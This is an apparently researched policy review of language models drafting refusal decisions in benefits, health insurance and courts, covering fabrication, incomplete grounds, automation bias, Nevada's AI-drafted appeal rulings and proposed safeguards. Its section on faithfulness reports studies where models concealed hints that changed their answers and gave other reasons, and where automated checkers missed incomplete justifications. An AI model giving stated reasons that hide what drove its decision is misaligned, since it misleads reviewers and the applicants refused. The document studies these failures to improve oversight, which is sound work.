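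Awan and Raza found no fabrication in 135 letters, but they compared every clinical detail with the file in only five. If those five were a random sample, the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as 45%. If the check of all 135 letters was reliable, the upper limit would be about 2%. The search also did not cover billing codes, which appeared in 45 of the letters. The prompt, as Awan and Raza describe it, did not supply these codes, so the models probably produced them from their training.

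The prompt contained nearly everything a good letter needed, so the models had few missing details to make up. Awan and Raza expect more fabrication when records are incomplete, as they often are in a benefits office.

### When the file is silent

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests how systems decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial when the patient's record is incomplete. Trial criteria often cover conditions that the record never mentions, so the researchers wrote rules for what to assume in each situation. They then measured how often two systems that work entirely in text reached the decision those rules required.

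The two systems, running on GPT-5 or its smaller version, reached the required decision in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the rules and in 65% to 68% with the rules in the prompt. Telling a model what to do about missing information therefore made little difference. The researchers got the best results, 71% to 81%, by selecting the right rule for each criterion and applying it before the system made its overall decision.

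An agency could have the same problem when deciding home care applications. Its rules might require staff to ask the applicant when the file does not show whether a relative helps with washing. A system that ignores this rule and assumes a relative helps will produce an unsupported reason, even if it summarises every document correctly.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that models often flagged early in their reasoning that a question might lack the information needed to answer it, but they seldom declined to answer. Newer models may do better than those tested.

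Language models may also fail to find the relevant records. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency and its case notes. The models could help trace themes through a family's case, but they could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's goals, especially in complex cases. British asylum summaries pose a similar risk, because a caseworker may never see the page that matters.

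### Right decision, incomplete grounds

A model can also reach the right decision for invalid reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses both correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although the claimant has a valid waiver. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Scoring only the outcomes would give both responses full marks.

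Zhao and colleagues gave six models 904 problems about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, and collected 16 answers per problem from each model. For each problem, they had a list of the conditions a full justification must address, with the rule and evidence for each condition. On average, 40% of the correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds, ranging from 25% for the best model to 77% for the worst.

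This standard is stricter than the usual legal one. If one valid ground is enough to reject a claim, a court may not care that the letter left out two others, but Zhao and colleagues count that justification as incomplete. The 40% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the stated reasons were false.

They also tested whether existing automated checkers could detect incomplete justifications. Given one complete and one incomplete justification, both for correct decisions, the best of 18 checkers would rate the complete one higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker they trained for this task reached 69%. An agency that uses a second model to approve the first model's letters may therefore get little protection against incomplete justifications.

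### Testing what drove the answer

To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. If the model argues for B only on the merits, its stated reason is unfaithful, even if B is correct.

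Yanda Chen and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, released up to early 2026, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. They acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 54% of the time on average.

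Three methods of grading the reasoning gave scores up to 13 percentage points apart on the same answers, but the differences between models are much larger.

The text the grader reads also matters. Reasoning models write out their working before giving a final answer, and an agency would probably take its letter from that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its working but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. The answer therefore disclosed the hint in only about a third of cases. An agency that kept only the letter would have lost much of the evidence about what influenced it.

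In a benefits office, the hint could be a risk score or a supervisor's note. If the prompt for the home-care case included the man's risk score, the model might recommend refusal because of the score but cite the late form as the reason. The agency could check for this by rerunning the file without the score. The published tests used exam questions, so their percentages do not show how often this happens in decision letters.

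Researchers can also change the facts a system cites as its reason and see whether the decision changes. The clinical-trial researchers edited rejected patients' records to remove the obstacles the system had named, then ran the system again. In text-only systems, the decision changed in only 27% to 65% of the edited cases, depending on the system.

Some of the other stated reasons may still have been true. The researchers used a language model to edit the records, and a clinician who checked a sample considered only about 80% of the edits valid. Also, if a patient failed for two reasons and the system named only one, removing the named reason would leave the rejection in place even though that reason was true.

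### A true reason that leads nowhere

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied refusals with more than one cause. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the US$100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by saying that the family's assets were too high. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

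Arunkumar turned the rules for food aid, public housing and student aid into programs that calculate the decision exactly. He did the same with four sets of rules about access to computer systems. He then gave 20 models an application, the refusal and the rules, and asked them to explain the refusal. He used the programs to check whether any change to the facts in the explanation could lead to approval.

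When a refusal had several causes, explanations from five leading commercial models passed this test 92% to 99% of the time. Explanations from medium-sized open models passed 44% to 97% of the time, and those from small ones 23% to 70%. More causes made the task harder, and even the commercial models averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

The test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it mentions would change the decision, even if it doesn't identify that change. When 13 models, mostly small, wrote advice directly to the applicant, following it exactly as written led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

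Checking whether an explanation's reasons are true does not show whether acting on it would get the request approved. Three AI judges in Arunkumar's study rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons, but these ratings barely separated the explanations that could help from those that could not. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge separated them almost perfectly. An automated check may therefore work if the agency uses it to test whether an explanation could help, rather than whether its reasons are correct.

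An insurer that gives only one true reason out of three would arguably still meet the American rule that a prior authorization refusal must state a specific reason.

The simplest remedy in the experiment, asking the model for every rule that caused the refusal, raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Three small models did even better, averaging 95%, when Arunkumar gave them the complete list of reasons the program had calculated.

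Some applicants cannot change the fact that disqualifies them, such as their citizenship. In 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several causes, depending on the scheme, nothing the applicant could reasonably do would have led to approval. An honest letter would tell the applicant this, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' letters did. He drew his cases from all possible combinations of facts, not from real applications, so his figures do not estimate how often real letters mislead people.

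### Letting a program apply the rules

The clinical-trial researchers built VERDICT, a system that uses a language model to read the documents but not to make the decision. The model first breaks the trial's criteria into small conditions that the system can check one by one. It then looks for each condition in the patient's record and marks it as found, assumed under a stated rule, or unknown. It links each fact it finds to the supporting passage.

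A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then derives the decision. If the patient's eligibility depends on an unknown fact, VERDICT treats the patient as eligible and lists that fact as an assumption. It also calculates the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. A language model then puts the results into words.

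VERDICT derives the decision and the conditions for reversing it from the same calculation, so they match by design if the language model has translated the documents correctly. It was also somewhat more accurate than the text-only systems. On 363 patient-trial pairs, using GPT-5-mini, it scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches, against 0.78 for the best text-only system. One clinician also compared a small sample of explanations without knowing which system had written them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation to one text-only system's in 13 of 16 comparisons and rated the other three as ties. Against a second system, VERDICT won 11, tied two and lost three.

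Most of the risk moves to the language model's reading of the file. VERDICT disagreed with the official answer in 59 of the 363 cases. In 31 of these, it had made a different assumption about missing information, and in ten it had misread the text. If the language model recorded an assessor's visit that never took place, the solver would draw a valid conclusion from a false fact. A reviewer would be more likely to catch this error than in an ordinary letter, because the link to the supporting passage would not lead to an assessor's report. But the researchers warn that a formal derivation can look authoritative even when it starts from a subtle mistake.

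An agency would also have to write its rules precisely enough for a solver, including rules for missing facts. That is feasible for an asset limit of US$100,000 but much harder for a standard such as "reasonable" care, on which two conscientious officials might disagree. A language model still writes the final explanation, so someone would have to check it against the solver's results. The test records were synthetic and often much shorter than real hospital notes, which probably made them easier to read.

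### What caseworkers do with bad advice

Most agencies and insurers rely on a person to catch such mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were wrong.

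On average, caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, while those with suggestions got 70%. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got 76%.

The effect of a wrong suggestion is more relevant to a false reason in a draft letter. On the 35 questions where the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers scored 38% alone, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy from 75% to 30%. Many of them must have abandoned an answer they would otherwise have got right, which is an example of automation bias.

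Whether a chatbot helps overall therefore depends on how hard the questions are. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one took away 45, so the chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time to break even. Across all 35 questions, about 36% would be enough. The 81% figure is rough because there were only four easy questions, but it suggests that an agency could do the most damage by adding a mediocre tool to routine work that its staff already do well.

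The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was only 0.04. They also ignored some good advice, as those with a perfectly accurate chatbot still got only 65% of hard questions right. Telling staff to be more sceptical might therefore make them reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

The caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, so they could not check the suggestions. An official who can consult the case file might do better.

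### Checking advice against the file

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued never responds and the court can rule for the creditor by default. Court staff are supposed to check more than a dozen legal requirements first, and they have about four minutes per case. The reviewers in this study had the case file.

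The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. It discards any quotation that it cannot find in those documents, which should stop invented quotations from reaching the reviewer. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

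Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students working alone, and they were 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that those working alone had noticed.

The evidence that the assistant protects debtors is more mixed. Much of the improvement came from students raising fewer false alarms about sound cases. In the eleven reviews with a defect that should have blocked the judgment, the assisted students caught the defect nine times and the others eight times. The difference was much clearer when a creditor had asked for more than it was entitled to. The assisted students caught this in 17 of 18 reviews, and the others in 11.

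The two experiments differed in too many ways besides the use of citations to show that citations solve automation bias. The law students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and the documents, while the caseworkers answered from memory. A citation also helps more with a false statement than with an omission. A reviewer can open a quoted passage in seconds, but has to search the file to check a claim that it contains no evidence of something.

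Seeing a model's arguments may also help reviewers catch its errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a model's arguments were more accurate on the questions it got wrong than people who saw only its answer. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It is plausible, though, because a reason such as "our assessor visited you on 3 March" gives a reviewer something specific to check, unlike a bare recommendation to refuse.

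The evidence that summaries help reviewers is weaker. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original text cut their review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The Home Office's pilot found that summaries saved time, but its caseworkers were reading interview transcripts rather than legal complaints.

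### Would a human official have done better?

People also make mistakes and give reasons that did not drive their decisions. Before testing the assistant, Worledge and colleagues examined 188 debt cases in which humans at the Los Angeles court had already ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

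*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided a simulated war crimes appeal in an earlier experiment. That experiment varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether he came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o's decisions on the same materials followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students' decisions had.

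A judge in this experiment who was swayed by sympathy but wrote only about precedent would fail the same test as a model that hides a planted hint. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. It would therefore be unfair to require perfectly faithful explanations from software while assuming that officials already give them.

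But this is a weak excuse for leaving a system untested. An agency can run a model on the same file repeatedly, changing one fact between runs, whereas an official remembers the file after the first reading. Researchers therefore have to give different versions to different officials and compare the averages, which cannot show what influenced a particular official's decision. A fault in a model may also affect every file it processes, while habits vary from one official to another.

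A fair experiment would have to compare officials who use AI with officials who don't, since that is usually the choice agencies face. Researchers could assign the same real files at random to both groups, keep the usual time limits, and plant some errors in the AI's drafts. Reviewers who did not know which group had written a letter would then check its reasons against the file. They would also need to count wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. None of the experiments described here compared the number of people an agency or insurer wrongly refuses with AI to the number it would have wrongly refused without it.

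## Proposals for what the system must read, record and have checked

An accurate model and a careful reviewer can still produce a bad refusal if neither has the key document. *AI Use in Prior Authorization* (Kannry, Koski and Toscos, 2026) gives a fictional example, written as a teaching scenario for a policy summit of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA).

Ms. J is 86, falls often and depends on a motorized wheelchair, which has broken. Her doctor asks her health plan for a new one. The plan's largely automated process refuses because she has had no physical therapy in five years and there is no evidence that she has tried a cane or walker. After more exchanges, the plan refuses again on the grounds that she already has a motorized wheelchair. When her doctor finally speaks to someone at the plan about the clinical facts, the plan approves the chair immediately. By then Ms.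 J has fallen at home and broken her hip.

The plan may not have fabricated anything. Ms. J does own a motorized wheelchair, and she may well have had no therapy for five years. But owning a wheelchair that doesn't move is no reason for her to be refused another, and her use of a motorized wheelchair has probably already shown that a cane is not enough.

### What the plan needed to know

The plan needed her full file, with dates. If she got her chair eight years ago after falling with a walker, a search of the last five years would miss the walker. The plan also needed the rule in force on the day of the request. A rule for a first wheelchair might require a patient to try a cane, while a rule for replacements might depend only on whether anyone can repair the old one.

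Her medical records may not describe the condition of the old chair, because the repair shop would have written that report. The plan also needed the earlier correspondence to see what her doctor had already answered and how long she had been without a chair. Kannry and colleagues point out that the exchanges did not seem to reflect the passing time or the danger to the patient.

"No evidence that she has tried a walker" can mean that she never tried one or that nobody looked in the right place. When an item is missing, the system should ask for it or pass the case to a person rather than treat the gap as a reason to refuse. Prompting the system to do this may not be enough, since models in the clinical-trial experiment hardly improved when given rules about missing information. A separate program could block any refusal while a required entry, such as the condition of the current chair,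 is blank.

Asking also takes time, and Ms. J is in danger while she waits. The plan should ask for everything at once, set a date for a clinician to phone the doctor, and perhaps pay for a rental chair in the meantime. If the doctor never replies, the plan may be justified in refusing, but its stated reason should be that it has no repair report, not that she doesn't need the chair.

The easiest fix may be in the doctor's office. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that AI could help doctors' staff check that requests are complete. Such a tool could have reminded staff to attach the repair report before sending the request to the plan.

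### Reading more without exposing more

Ms. J's full file may also contain psychiatric notes or details about her family that have nothing to do with wheelchairs. The plan could give the system only records about her mobility, her equipment and the request, but whoever selects those records might leave out a page the decision depends on. Removing her name would do little harm to the decision, but removing dates would make it worse, because the system could no longer tell that the chair broke after the plan last recorded it as working.

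Limiting how a vendor may reuse a person's file protects her with less loss of accuracy than limiting what the system may read. The plan can let the vendor's system search the whole file but forbid the vendor to train other products on it or use it for marketing. It can also restrict who sees the results. Deleting everything quickly would be a mistake, though, because she may need the material for an appeal.

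### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) has tried to combine wide access with limits of this kind. It uses a Google system to draft rulings when people appeal decisions on unemployment benefits. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the original design in 2024. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, retrieves relevant material from a database of state unemployment law and past appeals, and recommends a decision.

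The files can include tax records, social security numbers and health information. According to DETR, the contract bars Google from seeing information that identifies claimants and from using the confidential data for other purposes. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the data must stay in the continental United States and that the state controls the encryption keys. State senator Dina Neal objects that claimants' consent is not required, but consent may mean little to someone who has no income and fears a longer wait. A right to have a human write the ruling, without losing one's place in the queue, would give claimants a more realistic choice.

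A state employee called a referee still holds the hearing, then signs or revises the AI's draft. Under the original design, DETR investigates whenever the referee disagrees with the recommendation. The referee has heard the witnesses, so should notice a missing fact more easily than a British asylum caseworker who did not conduct the interview. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems.

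The contract requires the system's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. The system could propose 100 wrong decisions in 1,000 appeals and still meet this requirement. As described, the test checks only the decision, so a correct decision with a false reason might pass.

How much time the system saves depends on how carefully referees check its drafts. In *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025), DETR's head of IT said the draft took two minutes and the check another three to five. In 2026 the agency allowed five minutes for the draft and estimated 10 to 30 for the review. At that pace, a simple ruling that a referee could write in 15 minutes would take 15 to 35 with the system, while one that would otherwise take three hours would take at most 35 minutes. Nearly all the savings would come from complex cases, where errors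 are hardest to spot.

Some of the published results seem premature. Nevada DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that the system had cut decision times by up to 75%, and Route Fifty described it as already in use. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the launch was still weeks away because accuracy had been disappointing. The earlier figures probably came from tests or limited use.

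DETR has since begun using the system, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Neal said nobody had reviewed its failures or checked for automation bias. Another senator said lawmakers had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a human during their appeal. In August a legislative committee approved a request to draft an oversight bill for the session beginning in February 2027.

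A Nevada legal aid lawyer told Gizmodo that a court might be unable to overturn a ruling based on a hallucinated fact, because judges cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with their own. A court might still overturn the ruling if nothing in the transcript supports that fact, since courts that defer on facts usually require some evidence. But the claimant would have to find the error first. Published accounts do not mention whether DETR keeps the AI's draft alongside the signed ruling. Keeping it would help show where the error came from.

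### A record for the wheelchair refusal

Brandes proposes ten questions to be answered in the record of a contested decision. The answers must be true and must let an outsider explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The record should keep an AI system's output among the evidence and state separately who adopted it.

To fill in the questions for Ms. J's first refusal, some details have to be added to the scenario. Suppose the plan approved her first chair in 2018, after an assessor noted that she had fallen while using a walker. Rule 4 covers first wheelchairs and rule 7 covers replacements. An honest record of the refusal might read:

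| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | On 4 May 2026 her doctor wrote that she needs a new motorized wheelchair because hers is broken (request form, page 1) |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The form did not show whether the old chair was repairable |
| On what material did the plan decide? | The request form, claims from May 2021 to May 2026, and an AI summary of both; nobody opened the 2018 file |
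| Who or what decided? | A named clinician, who adopted the AI's recommendation |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Rule 4 requires therapy and a trial of a cane or walker; the claims show no therapy, and the form mentions neither aid |
| What was the result, and how long does it last? | Refused on 7 May, until new evidence arrives |
| What does the refusal not establish? | That she can walk safely or that the old chair works |
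| What must remain true for it to stand? | Rule 4 is the right rule, and she has never tried a walker |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, with the same documents and model version, except for the clinician's judgment |
| How can she challenge it? | Her doctor can call the clinician's direct line and show an earlier trial of a walker, or that rule 7 applies |

The refusal is still wrong, but the record makes it easy to see that the doctor asked for a replacement chair and the clinician applied the rule for first chairs.

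Linking each reason to a passage helps in different ways, depending on the reason. The claims history supports the statement about therapy, at least for therapy that the plan paid for. The only basis for the statement about the walker is a blank space on the form, and the 2018 assessment contradicts it. For the later refusal, the plan could cite the genuine delivery record of the first chair, but a reviewer would have to notice that a delivery in 2018 is no evidence that the chair works in 2026, and that page 1 of the new request form describes it as broken.

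Software can check whether a record is complete and whether its parts agree, but Brandes shows that a false record can pass such checks. He rewrote an honest record so that a split vote appeared unanimous, and it passed all four of his automated checks. An honest record of a misapplied rule passed too, although a reader who reapplied the rule could find the error. To detect a false record, someone has to compare it with a source that the decision-maker did not write. An automatic log of opened documents, for example, would show whether the clinician had opened the 2018 file.

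The record should also be created at the time of the decision, to keep out reasons thought up afterwards. One of the checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, though a false timestamp would defeat it.

Brandes has not tested whether such records help people understand or challenge decisions. Writing ten careful answers for each refusal would also take staff time. Software could fill in the dates, documents and model version, but the explanation would be no more reliable than the refusal letter if a language model wrote both.

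### Minimum standards for agencies and insurers

Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, derive minimum standards for US public agencies from the Administrative Procedure Act and related case law. They address language models that write general regulations, not decisions on individual cases, and call their analysis provisional.

Ascher and Lewis think an agency must explain how it chose and prompted its model, how it validated the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Courts already expect similar explanations when agencies rely on mathematical models. Ascher and Lewis also think officials must work through the problem themselves. They doubt officials could do this under a DOGE proposal that allowed 12 minutes to review each AI-generated plan for cutting regulations.

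They add that officials probably have some duty not to prejudge the matter, and that a prompt can rule out other answers completely. An agency deciding Ms. J's case could ask the system, "Does her file meet rule 7, and what is missing?", but it should not ask for grounds to refuse her.

The closest precedent for AI summaries concerns public comments on proposed regulations. A federal appeals court has said that officials who rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach their duty to consider those comments. By analogy, an official who relied on a summary that left out the repair report might not have considered Ms. J's evidence. But the limits of this precedent are unclear, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not bind a private health plan.

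Mello and colleagues propose stricter requirements for insurers, which would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. Mello and colleagues accept that this saves less time, but they are concerned that a summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer.

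This goes further than most laws on human review, which let a clinician sign a refusal that AI has recommended. If regulators read it broadly, it might also rule out some useful help. A tool that highlighted the word "broken" on the doctor's form would direct the clinician to the original evidence rather than replace it. Similar highlights helped law students in one experiment. A sensible rule could permit highlighting but prohibit summaries and recommendations. Regulators would also need access logs to check whether an insurer's attestation is true.

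Even a clinician working without AI could refuse Ms. J's request if the repair report never arrived. Mello and colleagues therefore also want insurers to update their tools when coverage policies change, train staff to recognise common AI errors and collect reports of hallucinations. One large insurer reportedly has 1,000 AI tools, too many to supervise closely, so they would scrutinise most closely the ones that could wrongly indicate that a request does not qualify. Nobody has tested these proposals together.

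### Using AI to examine the government

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make government easier to scrutinise, whereas the standards above treat it mainly as a risk to control. Agencies need expertise to handle complex problems, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to follow their decisions. American law has responded by requiring records and procedures, but these have also become hard to follow. For example, a recent change to a single air-pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

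AI could search such material quickly and reveal the assumptions behind a decision. In a case like Ms. J's, an auditor could use it to find every refusal that gave "already has a wheelchair" as a reason, then identify those where the doctor had reported that the chair was broken. No single patient could see that pattern, and a human team might need months to find it. The auditor would still have to read the files, because the AI can also misread them.

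Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new legal procedure. An update that made the system ignore records older than five years might qualify, since the system could then treat a patient who tried a walker more than five years ago as never having tried one. Courts would defer less to an agency's expertise and more to evidence that it had audited its AI against set standards.

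The third change would make oversight cheaper, since one audit can cover thousands of decisions. But it could hurt someone with an unusual case, because a system could pass its audit with 98% of its reasons supported and still give Ms. J a false one. Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic arrangement with existing technology, after testing it in each field, but the legal changes are still proposals.

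### Comparing five safeguards

Agencies and insurers already use parts of some of these measures, but using a safeguard is different from measuring whether it prevents wrongful refusals.

| Safeguard | Fault it can catch | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may approve, but only humans may refuse | A refusal that software would have issued alone | Clinicians' time; some unnecessary approvals | In use in Medicare's WISeR pilot and some Medicaid plans, where AI may still inform the human; the stricter version is only proposed |
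| Random audits of refusals | False reasons and wrong refusals that nobody appeals | Expert time to read whole files | Michigan's review of fraud findings and the Home Office's checks of summaries found many faults |
| Reviewer reads the file before the AI's draft | Omissions, invented facts and automation bias | Most of the time the draft would save | Nevada's referees hear the evidence first; no published results on errors caught |
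| Notice to the person, with the AI's summary | Errors about the person's own life | Little money; more questions and appeals | Notice of AI use appeared in Kémy Adé's Canadian refusal; sharing the summary is only proposed |
| Suspension when errors pass a threshold | A fault that affects many cases | Backlogs and spare staff | Nevada set an accuracy requirement before launch; automatic suspension is only proposed |

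Automatic approval would help Ms. J only if the system recognised that her request met the rule for replacements. Kannry and colleagues mention another route to automatic approval, the proposed Gold Card Act, which would grant it to requests from doctors with an approval rate of at least 90% in the previous year. This would spare reliable doctors a lot of paperwork. But wrongful refusals would lower a doctor's approval rate, so the doctors whose patients most needed protection from a faulty system might not qualify.

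Kannry and colleagues also want payers to use appeal results to improve their AI tools. Since people appeal few refusals, payers would need random audits to learn about the rest. These audits may still miss a fault in a rare type of request. If one refusal in 200 concerns a replacement wheelchair, a random sample of 400 refusals would include about two of them. Auditors should therefore take extra cases from rare types of request where a mistake could cause serious injury.

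Reading the file before the AI's suggestion should be tested, since the experiments with caseworkers and law students did not vary the order in which people saw the evidence and the suggestion. A clinician who started with page 1 of the request form would learn that the chair was broken before seeing any argument for refusal. To limit the burden on staff, the plan could require this order only for refusals and let them use drafts freely for approvals.

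Notifying people that AI was used takes little effort but is easy to do badly. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says it is unclear whether benefit claimants in Nevada will learn that AI is processing their appeals. A sentence disclosing that the plan used AI would do little for Ms. J, but a copy of the summary would let her correct its claim that there was no evidence of a walker.

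A suspension rule needs a large enough sample. Suppose the plan is to check 100 random refusal letters a month and suspend the system if more than ten contain an unsupported reason. If the true rate of such letters is 20%, the check will trigger a suspension more than 99% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the check will trigger one by mistake only about 1% of the time. With 20 letters and a limit of two, the check would miss a true rate of 20% in about one month out of five.

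The agency should also decide in advance who will handle cases during a suspension. If it has cut staff because of the system, it may otherwise be reluctant to switch the system off. It should also reopen the refusals that the faulty version influenced, because a suspension alone protects only future applicants and would not get Ms. J her chair.
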